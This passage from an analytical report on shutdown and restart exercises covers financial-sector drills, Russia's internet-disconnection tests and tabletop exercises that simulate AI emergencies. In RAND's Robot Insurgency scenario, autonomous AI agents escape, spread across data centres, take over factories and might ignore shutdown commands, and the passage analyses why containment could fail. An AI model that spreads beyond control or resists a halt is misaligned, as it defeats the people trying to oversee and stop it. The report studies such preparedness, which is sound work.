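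The Bank does not appear to have published the number of participants in SIMEX 24 or any findings, so it is unclear how long the simulated restart took, which services came back first, or whether every firm accepted the closure. Discretion is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses in the restart plan would be useful to an attacker. But the British exercise that came closest to a planned halt therefore provides almost no public evidence about how difficult one would be.

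The next edition is SIMEX26. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* web page describes a stress test, aligned with SIMEX26, of disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers. The Bank launched it in April 2026 and plans to publish findings in summer 2027. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public account of SIMEX26 itself.

A smaller version of this scenario occurred on 20 October 2026, when a Google Cloud outage disrupted online services at several British banks (Associated Press, *Google Cloud outage hits U.K. banks*, 2026). YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026) attributes the outage to a power failure and lists Lloyds, HSBC and Revolut among the banks affected. Three months earlier, the Treasury designated four global cloud providers as critical to the financial sector, which lets regulators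 demand information from them and test their resilience.

The Bank will add threats from advanced AI to its stress test in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It is also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate during simultaneous cyber incidents. A test of attacks that use AI would not show how banks would manage if they lost their own AI systems.

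### Losing a supplier in Quantum Dawn VII

Quantum Dawn exercises have usually dealt with the loss of part of the financial system. The 2013 edition focused on the decision to close the stock markets, and the 2015 edition on keeping them open under attack, according to *SIFMA's Quantum Dawn VII After-Action Report* by the consulting firm Protiviti. Protiviti helped run the 2023 edition, in which more than 1,000 people from over 170 financial institutions responded to the loss of a single supplier.

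The supplier was a fictional company called Mammoth, which firms around the world used to trade US government bonds and borrow against them. It went offline on the first day, and SIFMA, the securities industry association, opened its crisis centre and called firms together to find out which were affected. On the second day, firms reported on the damage and their recovery plans. On the third, they questioned Mammoth's chief executive and lawyer about whether its data could be recovered, then began deciding how to reconnect. The fault turned out to lie with Mammoth, not the cloud service that hosted it.

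In anonymous polls, 75% of participants said they had already lost a critical supplier. Nearly all said their firms had plans for such a loss, and 80% said those plans could handle an outage of 24 hours or more. But Protiviti notes that recovery from ransomware can take days or weeks, so a plan that works for only 24 hours may be far from enough. A bank that lost a supplier because of an AI halt could have the same problem, since officials might need weeks to judge whether the model was safe.

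### Why the cable cut was hardest

From 4 to 6 November 2025, about 1,000 participants in Quantum Dawn VIII, including staff from more than 100 financial institutions, discussed a scenario in which a hurricane flooded data centres in New Jersey and kept staff out of their offices. Somebody then cut a major transatlantic cable, disrupting communications between the United States and Europe. Ransomware also hit ACME, a fictional clearing house, which disconnected itself to avoid infecting others. The Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which runs the main clearing and settlement systems for US securities, cut its own links to ACME. Finally, a state actor claimed responsibility for cutting the cable and for the ransomware.

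Nearly two-thirds of participants in Quantum Dawn VIII were highly confident that their organisations could handle several crises at once, according to SIFMA. They were comfortable with the scenario's hurricane but found the cable cut the most challenging part. Protiviti's Andrew Retrum said in SIFMA's *Inside Quantum Dawn VIII* that about two-thirds had never tested such a cut or did not know whether they had.

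After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, many firms moved their data centres further apart to protect against storms. A bank can also put its generators above the flood line, but it doesn't own the cables that carry its data and may not know which ones they are. It may buy a backup connection from a second telecoms company without realising that both companies use the same cable. Stephen Byron of SIFMA thought cloud computing might be creating a similar risk by bringing firms' data centres back together.

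Testing each firm separately can also miss a shortage of shared backup capacity. Suppose four banks each need 60 units of capacity and have all chosen the same backup provider, which has 100 units to spare. Each bank's own test succeeds. But if the main cable fails and all four switch at once, they need 240 units and the backup fails too.

A British exercise found similar gaps. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Ministry of Defence took about 120 leaders through a scenario with several damaged cables and false satellite signals, according to the FCA's *Defence, Security, and Resilience Lab*. Firms understood their own weaknesses better than the ones they had in common. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said in December 2026 that many of the plans firms had designed alone failed in the exercise, YAC News reported.

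The evidence that the cable cut was hardest is fairly weak, because it comes from discussion and polls and nobody had to reroute any data. Firms could also choose which part of the scenario to focus on. Participants liked this, but it allowed a firm to avoid whatever it did worst.

Only 35% of poll participants also reported that essential staff had credentials to get through to their workplaces in an emergency, and the main scheme that issued them was ending. SIFMA notes that some controlled shutdowns require people on site, and an AI halt at a data centre could too.

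### A restart, step by step

Suppose a clearing house discovers at 11 a.m. that an attacker has been changing its trade records. The false records have reached many banks, and the authorities close the whole sector at noon. The most detailed public guidance on what to do next is the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* (2026). It draws on work by CMORG and the American financial industry, but it mainly covers a single firm rejoining a working system. Restarting the whole sector would require the same steps on a much larger scale.

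**The clearing house has to establish which records are correct.** Its last trustworthy backup is from 9 a.m. Staff restore this on clean machines, then use the buyers' and sellers' own records to reconstruct the three hours before the closure. If a seller recorded 1,000 shares and the buyer recorded 100, somebody has to find the original order. Unfinished transactions need separate treatment because the sender's records may show a payment at 11.59 that the recipient's do not, and sending it again could pay the recipient twice. The G7 group therefore suggests identifying all such transactions and setting them aside.

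Settlement, the exchange of money for securities, has to work before new trades are much use. The G7 group suggests that firms reconnect payments and settlement by starting with small transactions between selected partners, ideally on a test system and then on the live system outside business hours. They should agree beforehand what would count as success and how far to go back if a test fails.

The order of reconnection matters because banks use incoming money to fund outgoing payments. Suppose bank A owes B £100 million, B owes C £90 million and C owes A £95 million. If all three reconnect and the payment system offsets their debts, A and C each pay in £5 million and B receives £10 million. If A remains disconnected, B has to pay C the full £90 million without receiving anything from A, and could run short of cash even if it is financially sound.

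The authorities could wait for A, or the central bank could lend to B. Banks may also need to lend to customers whose incoming payments are late. After its 2022 stress test, the Bank of England emphasised the value of both this credit and plans for making payments another way.

When payment and settlement systems restart after a shutdown, firms must clear a backlog of delayed transactions. British payment systems handle more than £400 billion a day, and the country's securities depository settles more than £1 trillion, according to the Bank of England (2026). Sending the whole backlog at once could overwhelm systems that have only just restarted, so firms have to choose which transactions go first. A payment that keeps a clearing house solvent may deserve priority over thousands of household transfers, though customers would find this hard to accept. The Bank's 2024 stress test addressed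 this conflict, and the FCA confirmed how firms' duty to treat customers fairly applies when they prioritise payments that protect financial stability.

By the time trading reopens, firms should know what they own and be able to pay for what they buy. But prices may jump after several days without trading, and clearing houses demand extra cash from traders whose positions have lost value, so the first morning could put new strain on banks that have only just recovered. Exchanges usually open with an auction, which collects orders and finds one price at which many of them can trade. If a large broker is still disconnected, its customers miss the auction, so the authorities have to decide how many firms must be ready before the market can open fairly.

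### Who says a firm is safe

Earlier exercises showed that the sector had no agreed way for a firm to return to the market after a cyberattack. Their after-action reports called for a "market re-entry" protocol, according to SIFMA's *Reconnection Framework for Remediating Cyber Events* (2023), and SIFMA organised a working group to address this. In December 2025, SIFMA and the sector's coordinating council published an updated version of the framework with five steps: assess, remediate, assure, reconnect and recover (SIFMA, 2025).

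Under the G7 Cyber Expert Group's approach, someone accountable for security at the compromised firm signs a statement that the firm is ready to reconnect. The statement can include an assurance that the attacker has gone, test results and any remaining problems. Each client then decides for itself whether to reconnect. Its security staff assess the remaining technical risk, but the managers responsible for the business normally make the decision. In an emergency, security staff may cut the connection themselves.

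DTCC has stricter rules. Before it reconnects a firm, it requires an auditable report from an outside cybersecurity company, a statement from one of the firm's officers and an indemnity (a promise to cover losses), according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Greenlights Fixes for Wall Street System Glitches and Outages*. PolicyRisk's *Wall Street Clearing Firm Preps for Tech Glitches with Rule Tweaks* reports that the proposed version also called for at least 72 hours of normal operation and a series of tests. The indemnity gives an officer a strong reason to be honest about the firm's condition, but it could also make a healthy firm slow to return because its lawyers would worry about what they had missed.

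These arrangements could delay the restart after a full shutdown. If 50 firms each need a five-day outside inspection and only ten qualified teams are available, the last firms will wait 25 days to be cleared. Firms might also refuse to reconnect until others had done so safely. Somebody would have to decide which firms go first, and perhaps accept weaker evidence from those that everyone else depends on.

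The US government took on this role in 1933. President Franklin Roosevelt closed every American bank on 6 March, during a wave of panicked withdrawals. From 13 March, officials let the banks they considered sound reopen in stages, beginning in the 12 cities with Federal Reserve banks. Depositors soon returned much of the cash they had withdrawn, which suggests they trusted the government's judgement. Restarting AI services after a halt would also require a certifier the public trusted, and a developer vouching for its own model might not be enough.

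### September 2001 and Hurricane Sandy

The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed offices and telephone connections in Lower Manhattan. The New York Stock Exchange's building was intact, but trading could not be fair while so many brokers were cut off. US stock exchanges stayed closed until Monday 17 September, and firms used the weekend to test their connections.

The Federal Reserve kept its payment system running throughout. Some banks could not send payments, which left others short of cash. By 12 September the Federal Reserve had lent banks more than $45 billion, compared with a normal level well below $1 billion.

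Trading in US government bonds resumed on 13 September, before settlement had fully recovered. Failures to deliver bonds on time rose from less than $2 billion a day before the attacks to about $190 billion a day in the week ending 19 September. Damaged communications and records caused much of the problem at first, and a shortage of some bonds later made it worse. Reopening quickly helped investors, who needed prices and a way to raise cash, but it also added new trades to a backlog that firms were still struggling to clear.

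The market closure for Hurricane Sandy is closer to an AI halt because the exchanges chose to close before the damage occurred. The New York Stock Exchange first planned to shut its trading floor and continue electronically, but brokers worried about their employees' safety and about relying on a backup plan that many had not tested. Late on Sunday 28 October 2012, the exchanges agreed to close completely. They stayed shut on Monday and Tuesday and reopened on Wednesday.

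The bond market has no central exchange to close, so SIFMA recommended that dealers stop trading early on Monday and stay closed on Tuesday. This voluntary system works well partly because a dealer who ignores the recommendation will find few people to trade with. In an AI halt, companies would instead have an incentive to keep their models running, because they could win customers from rivals that stopped.

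Sandy also led to better testing. In 2014, the SEC adopted rules that require exchanges to include important member firms in annual tests of their backup systems. About 100 securities firms and 60 exchanges and other market bodies took part in the industry's 2025 test, according to SIFMA's *2025 Industry Test Results Summary* (2026). They attempted about 1,100 interactions, and nearly all succeeded. This is reassuring evidence that firms can connect to backup sites, but much weaker evidence that they could rebuild corrupted records.

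The closures of 2001 and 2012 also gave firms uninterrupted time to make repairs and test them. In ordinary weeks, firms can do some of this work at night, but American stock markets are moving towards a 23-hour trading day. SIFMA lists extended trading among the changes future exercises may need to cover.

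## Russia's tests of cutting itself off from the global internet

On the afternoon of 6 December 2024, the Russian state cut off Dagestan, a southern region of about three million people, from foreign websites and apps to see what would happen. The cutoff lasted a day, and residents had almost no warning.

Unlike the organisers of the other large exercise series, Russian officials switch off a service that people are using. This can expose failures that nobody thought to put in a script, but the government publishes almost no results. Most of the evidence comes from internet providers, outside monitors and users who complained.

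### How Russia can disconnect

Russia's "sovereign internet" law took effect in November 2019. Its stated aim is to keep the Russian part of the internet working if foreigners cut it off. Officials presented the law as a response to the "aggressive nature" of American cyber strategy, according to TechCentral's *Russia disconnected itself from the global Internet in tests* (2021). The law lets the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, take central control of the country's networks when officials identify a threat. It also requires a disconnection drill at least once a year.

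The state has three main technical tools. The most important, described in Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025), is filtering equipment that internet providers must install in their own networks. This equipment, known by its Russian initials, TSPU, examines traffic for signs of which website or type of program it belongs to. Roskomnadzor operates it remotely, so a provider may not know what the state is blocking. Several versions are in use, and a block that works in one city may fail in another.

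Another tool is control over the routes that traffic takes. The internet consists of thousands of networks that exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If Russian providers stop exchanging this information with foreign networks, or discard traffic bound for foreign addresses, messages cannot leave the country.

Russia also has a national copy of the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. To find a site ending in .ru, a provider's computer may first contact a root server for a list of the machines that handle .ru names. Organisations outside Russia manage the root servers. Russian providers have had to use the national copy since January 2021, and it lets them find .ru sites even if the root servers stop responding.

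| Tool | What it can cut off | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering equipment | Chosen websites, apps and types of connection, or everything outside an approved list | Catch traffic that goes around the equipment, or recognise every disguised connection |
| Control of routes | All foreign traffic that passes through Russian providers | Separate wanted from unwanted services at the same foreign address, or stop satellite links that avoid those providers |
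| National naming system | Ordinary access to any site whose name the state removes | Stop people who use another naming system or already have the numerical address |

The national naming system has already served as both a backup and a means of censorship. In January 2024, a fault in the security checks on addresses made many .ru sites unreachable, and Roskomnadzor said that providers using the national system were unaffected. In February 2026, at least 13 sites, including YouTube and WhatsApp, disappeared from the national system, according to *Russia*, a Human Rights Watch commentary. Anyone who looked them up there would have got a response saying that they did not exist.

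### The drills from 2014 to 2023

The communications ministry held the first drill in July 2014, with the security services and telecoms companies. The drill reportedly exposed weaknesses, which Russia's Security Council discussed that October. There appear to be no outside measurements of a disconnection and no reports of users losing service, so it was probably a technical exercise that did not actually cut Russia off from the global internet.

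The first drill under the new law took place in December 2019. A ministry spokesman had described it beforehand as a way to explore how outside interference might affect Russian networks (The Moscow Times, 2019). The government afterwards declared it a success. Grover and Basu, in *Russia's sovereign internet (2019 onward)*, write that Russia "unplugged" its network, but they also note that few details are public and that ordinary users reportedly noticed nothing.

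The claim was probably exaggerated. If the whole country had lost its foreign links for even a few minutes, foreign sites would have stopped loading for tens of millions of people, and Russian networks would have disappeared from the routing records that researchers around the world monitor. There seems to be no evidence of either. Officials may have tested something useful on a small part of the network, but the lack of disruption is not evidence that Russia could manage without the global internet. The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test ‘sovereign internet’* (2024) cites experts who considered earlier trials unsuccessful and shorter than expected, but it does not specify which trials.

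The pandemic stopped the 2020 drill, according to Márquez in *Russia Has a New, Digital Iron Curtain*. The next one ran from 15 June to 15 July 2021. An agency report published by TechCentral, citing documents seen by the Russian business daily RBC, said that Russia had managed to disconnect from the global internet. But an unnamed telecoms source told RBC only that the drill had "tested the capabilities" of physical disconnection, according to The Moscow Times (2021). Another source said that officials had provisionally judged the drill successful. Again, there appears to be no independent measurement showing a nationwide disconnection, and no widespread complaints from users.

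The test on the night of 4 July 2023 may have been more disruptive. Roskomnadzor said it had succeeded, but four of the largest telecoms companies would not confirm this, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Russia tightens control over the internet*. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, said in Scientific American's *Russia Is Trying to Leave the Internet and Build Its Own* that the test had knocked out the railway system and a major goods-shipping system. This would be evidence of hidden dependencies, but Russian Railways blamed a cyberattack for the failure of its website and app that day. Without technical records from the railway, it is hard to tell which account is right.

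The number of drills is uncertain. In late 2024, Meduza's *Russia's federal censorship agency plans 'routine' tests disconnecting the Russian Internet* listed only three, in 2019, 2021 and 2023. Human Rights Watch counted at least seven by mid-2025. The law requires the authorities to publish a schedule each year, but they have consistently failed to do so.

### Twenty-four hours in Dagestan

The December 2024 test left much better evidence. On 13 November, Russia's central bank wrote to financial institutions about an upcoming disconnection exercise, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Ramps Up Internet Censorship*. Roskomnadzor said that such tests were routine and did not affect ordinary users.

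On 6 December, the Dagestani provider Ellco told subscribers that restrictions would begin at 16:00 because Roskomnadzor was practising disconnection from the foreign internet. www1.ru's *Roskomnadzor disconnected part of Russia from the foreign Internet in test mode* (2024) reproduced the notice. Providers said the restrictions would end at 16:00 the next day, and the monitoring group NetBlocks measured a disruption of about 24 hours. Roskomnadzor confirmed the test in Dagestan, according to Tom's Guide's *Russia disrupts internet connection across several regions*. Users in neighbouring Chechnya and Ingushetia reported similar problems.

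People lost access to YouTube, Google and WhatsApp, as the planners presumably intended. Telegram failed too, but the test may not have been the cause, because users in all three regions had been reporting blocks on it since October. Most virtual private networks (VPNs), which get around blocks by routing traffic through a server elsewhere, also stopped working. A few still worked, according to experts at the Russian digital rights group Roskomsvoboda cited in TechRadar's *Russia disconnects several regions from the global internet* (2024). This suggests that Roskomnadzor filtered traffic rather than cutting every foreign route, since a complete cut would have stopped any VPN that connected directly to a server abroad.

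The failures of domestic services were more surprising. Some people could not order a taxi through Yandex, a Russian company. Global Voices' *Shutting down the net* (2025) reports that Mikhail Klimarev, who runs an internet freedom group, said banking systems had stopped working and some video surveillance had gone offline. He did not say which banks or how many customers were affected. If he was right, some banking systems failed even though the central bank had given the industry three weeks' notice.

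A Russian service can depend on foreign ones. For example, during a cutoff, a passenger's taxi app might reach the company's server in Moscow but show a blank screen because its map comes from a foreign supplier. Even if the map loads, the server may need Apple or Google to deliver a notification to the driver's phone. The taxi company may never have listed either connection as essential, because both had always worked.

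Nobody appears to have published the cause of Yandex's failure. Yandex may have relied on a foreign component, which it would need to replace, or the filters may have blocked a Russian address by mistake, in which case Roskomnadzor would need to correct its equipment. Telling the two apart requires records from both the company and the filters, but providers had no insight into the test.

The test probably also missed many dependencies on foreign connections. Yandex's computers in Moscow could presumably still reach the foreign internet, so a service could fail in Dagestan only if something on the user's side needed a foreign connection. A national cut would also affect the company's own computers, and the damage would grow as stored copies of data went out of date and security certificates expired.

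### From drills to everyday shutdowns

On 14 and 15 January 2025, about a third of Russia's internet users lost access to most sites for roughly an hour each day. Some experts blamed a faulty update to the filters, while others suspected a test of a "whitelist", which blocks everything except approved sites. Klimarev put the cost at $16.8 million an hour, which can only be a rough estimate because some people presumably shopped later instead.

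The authorities then began shutting down mobile internet across much of the country. Unlike the Dagestan test, a mobile shutdown can stop Russian services as well as foreign ones. Monitors recorded 69 shutdowns in May 2025 and 655 in June, according to *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025) by the Polish research institute OSW. Kohanets reports in *Russia Recorded Nearly 12,000 Internet Shutdowns Since May 2025, Report Says* that a Russian monitoring project counted 11,903 between May and 29 December. These totals depend on how a monitor counts a shutdown that lasts several days or moves between towns, but the increase was clearly large.

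From September 2025, the authorities introduced a whitelist in at least 30 regions. It kept state websites, Yandex, Russian social networks, large online shops and several banks available during internet shutdowns. Users could not get around it with a VPN. The whitelist reduced the damage to listed companies, but a small shop with its own website could lose its customers to an approved competitor.

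On 1 March 2026, a directive gave Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, clearer powers to manage and reroute national traffic in a crisis. Rodeheffer's *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control* reports that a committee from the digital ministry, Roskomnadzor and the Federal Security Service (FSB) decides when to use them. Providers may take traffic off Roskomnadzor's equipment in extreme cases, but they must notify the regulator. Members of parliament denied that Russia planned to leave the global internet. One said that the country would disconnect fully, but only temporarily, if someone interfered in the September 2026 elections.

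Within days, mobile blackouts reached central Moscow and St Petersburg. According to Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026), they lasted nearly three weeks in Moscow and cost businesses there up to a billion roubles (about $12.5 million) a day, or roughly $250 million over 20 days. An estimate by the newspaper Kommersant, cited in Peterstam's *The Slow Death of the Russian Internet* (2026), works out at $7–13 million a day. Couriers, taxis and shops suffered most, and OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) found that businesses had received no advance notice or clear timetable.

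Officials gave more warning that October. They announced daytime restrictions inside Moscow's Third Ring Road from 27 to 29 October, during two international summits, and published the starting times (Meduza, *Mobile internet to be restricted in central Moscow October 27-29*, 2026). Voice calls, Wi-Fi and approved sites were to stay available. On 23 November, mobile and home internet failed for users in Moscow and St Petersburg. The cause was unknown when Meduza published *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026). As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public account of a later official drill comparable to the one in Dagestan.

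People and institutions have adapted by buying older equipment. State purchases of landline phones tripled in the first eight months of 2026, according to Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landline phones* (2026). The head of Rostelecom, the state telecoms company, advised Russians to keep a landline phone at home "like a fire extinguisher".

### Readiness or control

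Roskomnadzor says that the drills check whether important services would survive deliberate outside interference. The danger is real. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, some foreign companies stopped issuing the certificates that prove a Russian website is genuine. An FSB representative said that year that the state had seriously considered disconnecting from the rest of the internet because of a wave of cyberattacks. A government that might have to disconnect in an emergency has good reason to test beforehand whether the country's banks would still work.

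The other interpretation is that the state is learning how to cut off a region's communications during unrest. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, noted that Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia have Muslim majorities and recent histories of instability. The authorities had already cut communications in Ingushetia during protests in 2018. In OC Media's *As Russia further restricts the internet, what does the future hold*, Sarkis Darbinyan, a Russian internet lawyer, said the Caucasus was probably a testing ground for methods later used in Moscow.

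The choice of region is inconclusive, because a small region far from the capital is also a sensible place to limit the damage from a risky test. The secrecy is stronger evidence, because a state preparing for a foreign cut-off would want every company to know what had broken so that it could fix its own systems. Officials may have told some companies privately, but the public silence fits better with a test of censorship. The test could also have served both purposes, since both use the same equipment.

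The reason for the later mobile shutdowns is also disputed. Officials say that Ukrainian drones can use mobile networks to navigate. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Strategic Snapshot* objects that shutdowns have also occurred in Siberia and the Far East, which it considers beyond the drones' range. Ukraine's June 2025 attack on a Siberian airbase weakens this objection, because the drones were launched from lorries nearby. Still, the drone threat does not explain why the authorities want people to use a state-backed messaging app, or why they have blocked the popular alternatives even when there is no attack.

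OSW raises a third possibility, that Russia is reducing its foreign links before a confrontation with NATO. It cites the chaotic way officials imposed the Moscow restrictions, but poor planning could just as easily explain the chaos.

### What a live test costs

A live cut can reveal a dependency that neither a bank nor its suppliers knew about, which the discussion of the cable cut in Quantum Dawn could not. An AI halt could produce similar surprises. For example, a clinic that had never knowingly bought an AI product might find that its appointment system relied on the halted model.

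In Russia, though, the people who were harmed had not agreed to take part. A resident of Dagestan told OC Media that during later drone alerts she could not pay by card in a shop. Shamil Khadulaev, a member of the region's civic advisory body, complained that people were paying for internet service they did not receive. The governor of Belgorod, a region on the Ukrainian border, warned that shutdowns could cause "needless deaths" because civilian warning systems rely on the internet. Objecting was also difficult. Authorities refused permission for rallies and arrested at least 20 people on 29 March 2026, according to JURIST's *HRW demands Russia restore full internet access*.

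Human Rights Watch argues that any restriction needs a clear legal basis and must be necessary and proportionate. A government that cuts mobile internet during a drone attack can weigh the harm against the lives it might save. It can justify a drill only by what it learns, which is worth much less if the companies that need to make repairs never see the results.

Secrecy also gained the planners very little. Surprise matters when testing how quickly people react, but a taxi app that needs a foreign map will fail whether or not its passengers know about the test. Roskomnadzor could have announced the hours in advance, as Moscow officials did in October 2026, and said which services it would restore at once if they failed. It could also have started with volunteers, for example by asking a few banks to block foreign connections at one branch each. Planners of a limited live trial without AI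 could take the same steps.

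## Exercises that have already simulated AI emergencies

The large exercise series rehearse attacks by hostile states or criminals. Since 2024, research organisations and governments have also run smaller exercises in which an AI system causes the emergency, comes under attack or stops working. Most were discussions that lasted a few hours. They are useful evidence of what officials would want to know before an AI halt, although no participant had to stop a running model.

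### RAND's Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, gives the fullest public account. It describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a security crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Each run took two hours and required no preparation, so RAND could repeat it with different groups.

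The groups varied greatly in experience. Across the four runs, 7 of the 50 players were current or former senior officials, 10 were current or former government staff and 33 were analysts. The third run had nine junior analysts and no senior officials, while the fourth had three senior officials, eight staff and no analysts. RAND invited officials from the intelligence agencies and the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce. RAND lists no players from AI developers, cloud companies or power and water utilities.

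In the first turn, players learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. It had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. A fictional intelligence assessment described similar attacks around the world, but nobody knew who was behind them.

All four groups tried to work out who was responsible, because the answer would determine their response. If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists had launched it, players might want China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

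The players never worked out for themselves who was behind the attack. They learned from the briefing for the second turn, set a week later, that autonomous AI agents had carried it out. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

The exercise therefore didn't test how officials would identify a dangerous model, which they would have to do before halting it. Players thought the government would need specialists who could capture copies of an agent and analyse them quickly. Many pointed out that most people with these skills work for AI companies. The government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the agents were doing.

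### What the players wanted to shut down

All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected and to isolate critical infrastructure from attack, but they doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. They did not know which machines were most at risk or how a shutdown would affect the economy. When they needed a list of what to protect, they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. That list covers whole industries, such as energy and water, so an official could not use it to decide which pumping station to disconnect first.

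Private companies make and run most of these machines, and some manufacturers are abroad. An infected robot might also ignore a shutdown command sent over the network, so some players suggested building a physical switch into each machine. Players in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights. The security risk is that an attacker who learned how to trigger the switches could stop thousands of machines at once.

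Most of these measures would not halt the AI itself. Switching off an infected robot stops it from hurting anyone, but the agent can keep running elsewhere. Disconnecting a water plant protects it, but its staff then have to run it by hand. The players came closest to a halt when they proposed isolating data centres that might be compromised, which would cut off the computers the agents ran on. They thought this was worth doing whoever was responsible, along with strengthening cyber defences and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. In the second turn they also discussed much more drastic counterattacks, including electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

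By then, isolating data centres might have been too late. Suppose the agents start at two sites and the number of sites doubles every day. They would be running at 256 sites after the week between the two turns. If officials then found and isolated 95% of these sites at once, about 13 would remain, and the agents would return to 256 in less than five days. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario described. A halt is much more likely to work while the dangerous model is still running on machines that its developer or a few cloud companies control.

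In all four runs, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and they wanted a plan to keep developing it during the crisis. A halt order would therefore have to specify which models defenders could keep, and someone would have to check that those models were safe.

### Where the four groups differed

Smith and colleagues do not report what each group finally recommended to the president, so it is unclear whether, for example, the experienced officials in the fourth run were more willing to shut things down than the junior analysts in the third. The differences they do report are mostly in what the groups discussed. Two groups considered how the public would react, and their members disagreed about what to ask of civilians. Some wanted people to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment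 needed for the recovery. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications too.

RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the suggested responses between runs, so some of the differences may come from the script.

Smith and colleagues describe what the players thought the government should prepare, rather than recommending one response to the attack. The priorities were a team that could analyse AI-enabled attacks quickly, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. Players in every run also wanted to set up a private channel to China before any crisis.

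Many players believed that the United States had not done this planning. Their belief is suggestive but limited evidence about the government's real plans. Some of the officials would probably have known about a shutdown plan if one existed, but most players were analysts, and nobody had prepared. In later runs, RAND may give players a finished playbook and ask them to criticise it. That format is better suited to testing a halt because it could reveal faults in a particular procedure as well as the lack of one.

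RAND has since used the format on a larger scale. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and starts a pandemic.

### AI companies in the room

CISA held two tabletop exercises in 2024 in which AI systems were the targets of attacks. The first took place in June at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, and lasted four hours. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), more than 50 specialists took part, including staff from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir.

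Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that the exercise helped the agency learn whom to contact at each company after an AI incident, and helped the companies learn whom to contact in government. RAND's players could not have achieved even this modest result, because they had no company representatives to ask.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes how the agency used the exercises to write a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. The second exercise tested a draft with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It explains what companies can voluntarily tell the government about an attack and what CISA will do with the information.

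Cooperation is easier in this kind of incident because a company whose model is under attack usually wants help. If the model itself were the danger, the company would have much more reason to delay or to argue that the evidence was weak. The playbook could help officials reach the right person at the company, but would be of little use if that person refused to switch the model off.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, simulated this more difficult kind of incident at a conference in Washington on 8 April 2025. In its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players represented foreign governments and American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company may have lost control of a system. Later they saw signs of foreign interference and heard that China may have developed artificial general intelligence,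 meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.

This scenario begins at a better moment for a halt than Robot Insurgency does, because the problem may still be confined to one company. But the officials have far less proof. Waiting for more could let the system escape, but if they order a halt and the intelligence is wrong, they will have closed down a leading company for nothing and perhaps helped a foreign rival that planted the story.

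The institute reports that teams debated how to verify the intelligence and contain the system, but not what they decided. Its published account does not list an AI company among the roles. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover them all. Even if he is right, a halt plan can be narrower, because the steps for stopping a model at a known data centre are much the same whether it was stolen, sabotaged or badly trained.

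### A model that the government paid for

RAND's European arm worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, on exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) presents the findings. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks.

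The government in the story had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. Acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The officials also had no reliable way to assess the model's risks, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. A government in this position has its own reasons to delay a halt, even before the company objects.

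The second turn introduced an equally capable rival model with few safeguards. It was open-weight, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. The government could have pressured FlowGPT's developer, but this would not have given it control over copies of the rival model. Restricting FlowGPT alone could now take a tool away from ordinary users while the criminals switched to the rival. The case for a halt would depend on how much worse FlowGPT was than the alternatives, and on whether the authorities could also stop large cloud companies from hosting the rival.

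The officials had no agreed thresholds, so they spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. This resembles the disagreement over the severity score in Cyber Storm IX. Such a debate would be more damaging in a halt, because a fast-moving model could spread while officials argued. Shamir and colleagues list the priorities that emerged, including thresholds agreed in advance, independent technical expertise and a better flow of information from developers. They suggest that governments could use public funding and contracts as leverage to obtain that information.

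### Rehearsing the loss of AI

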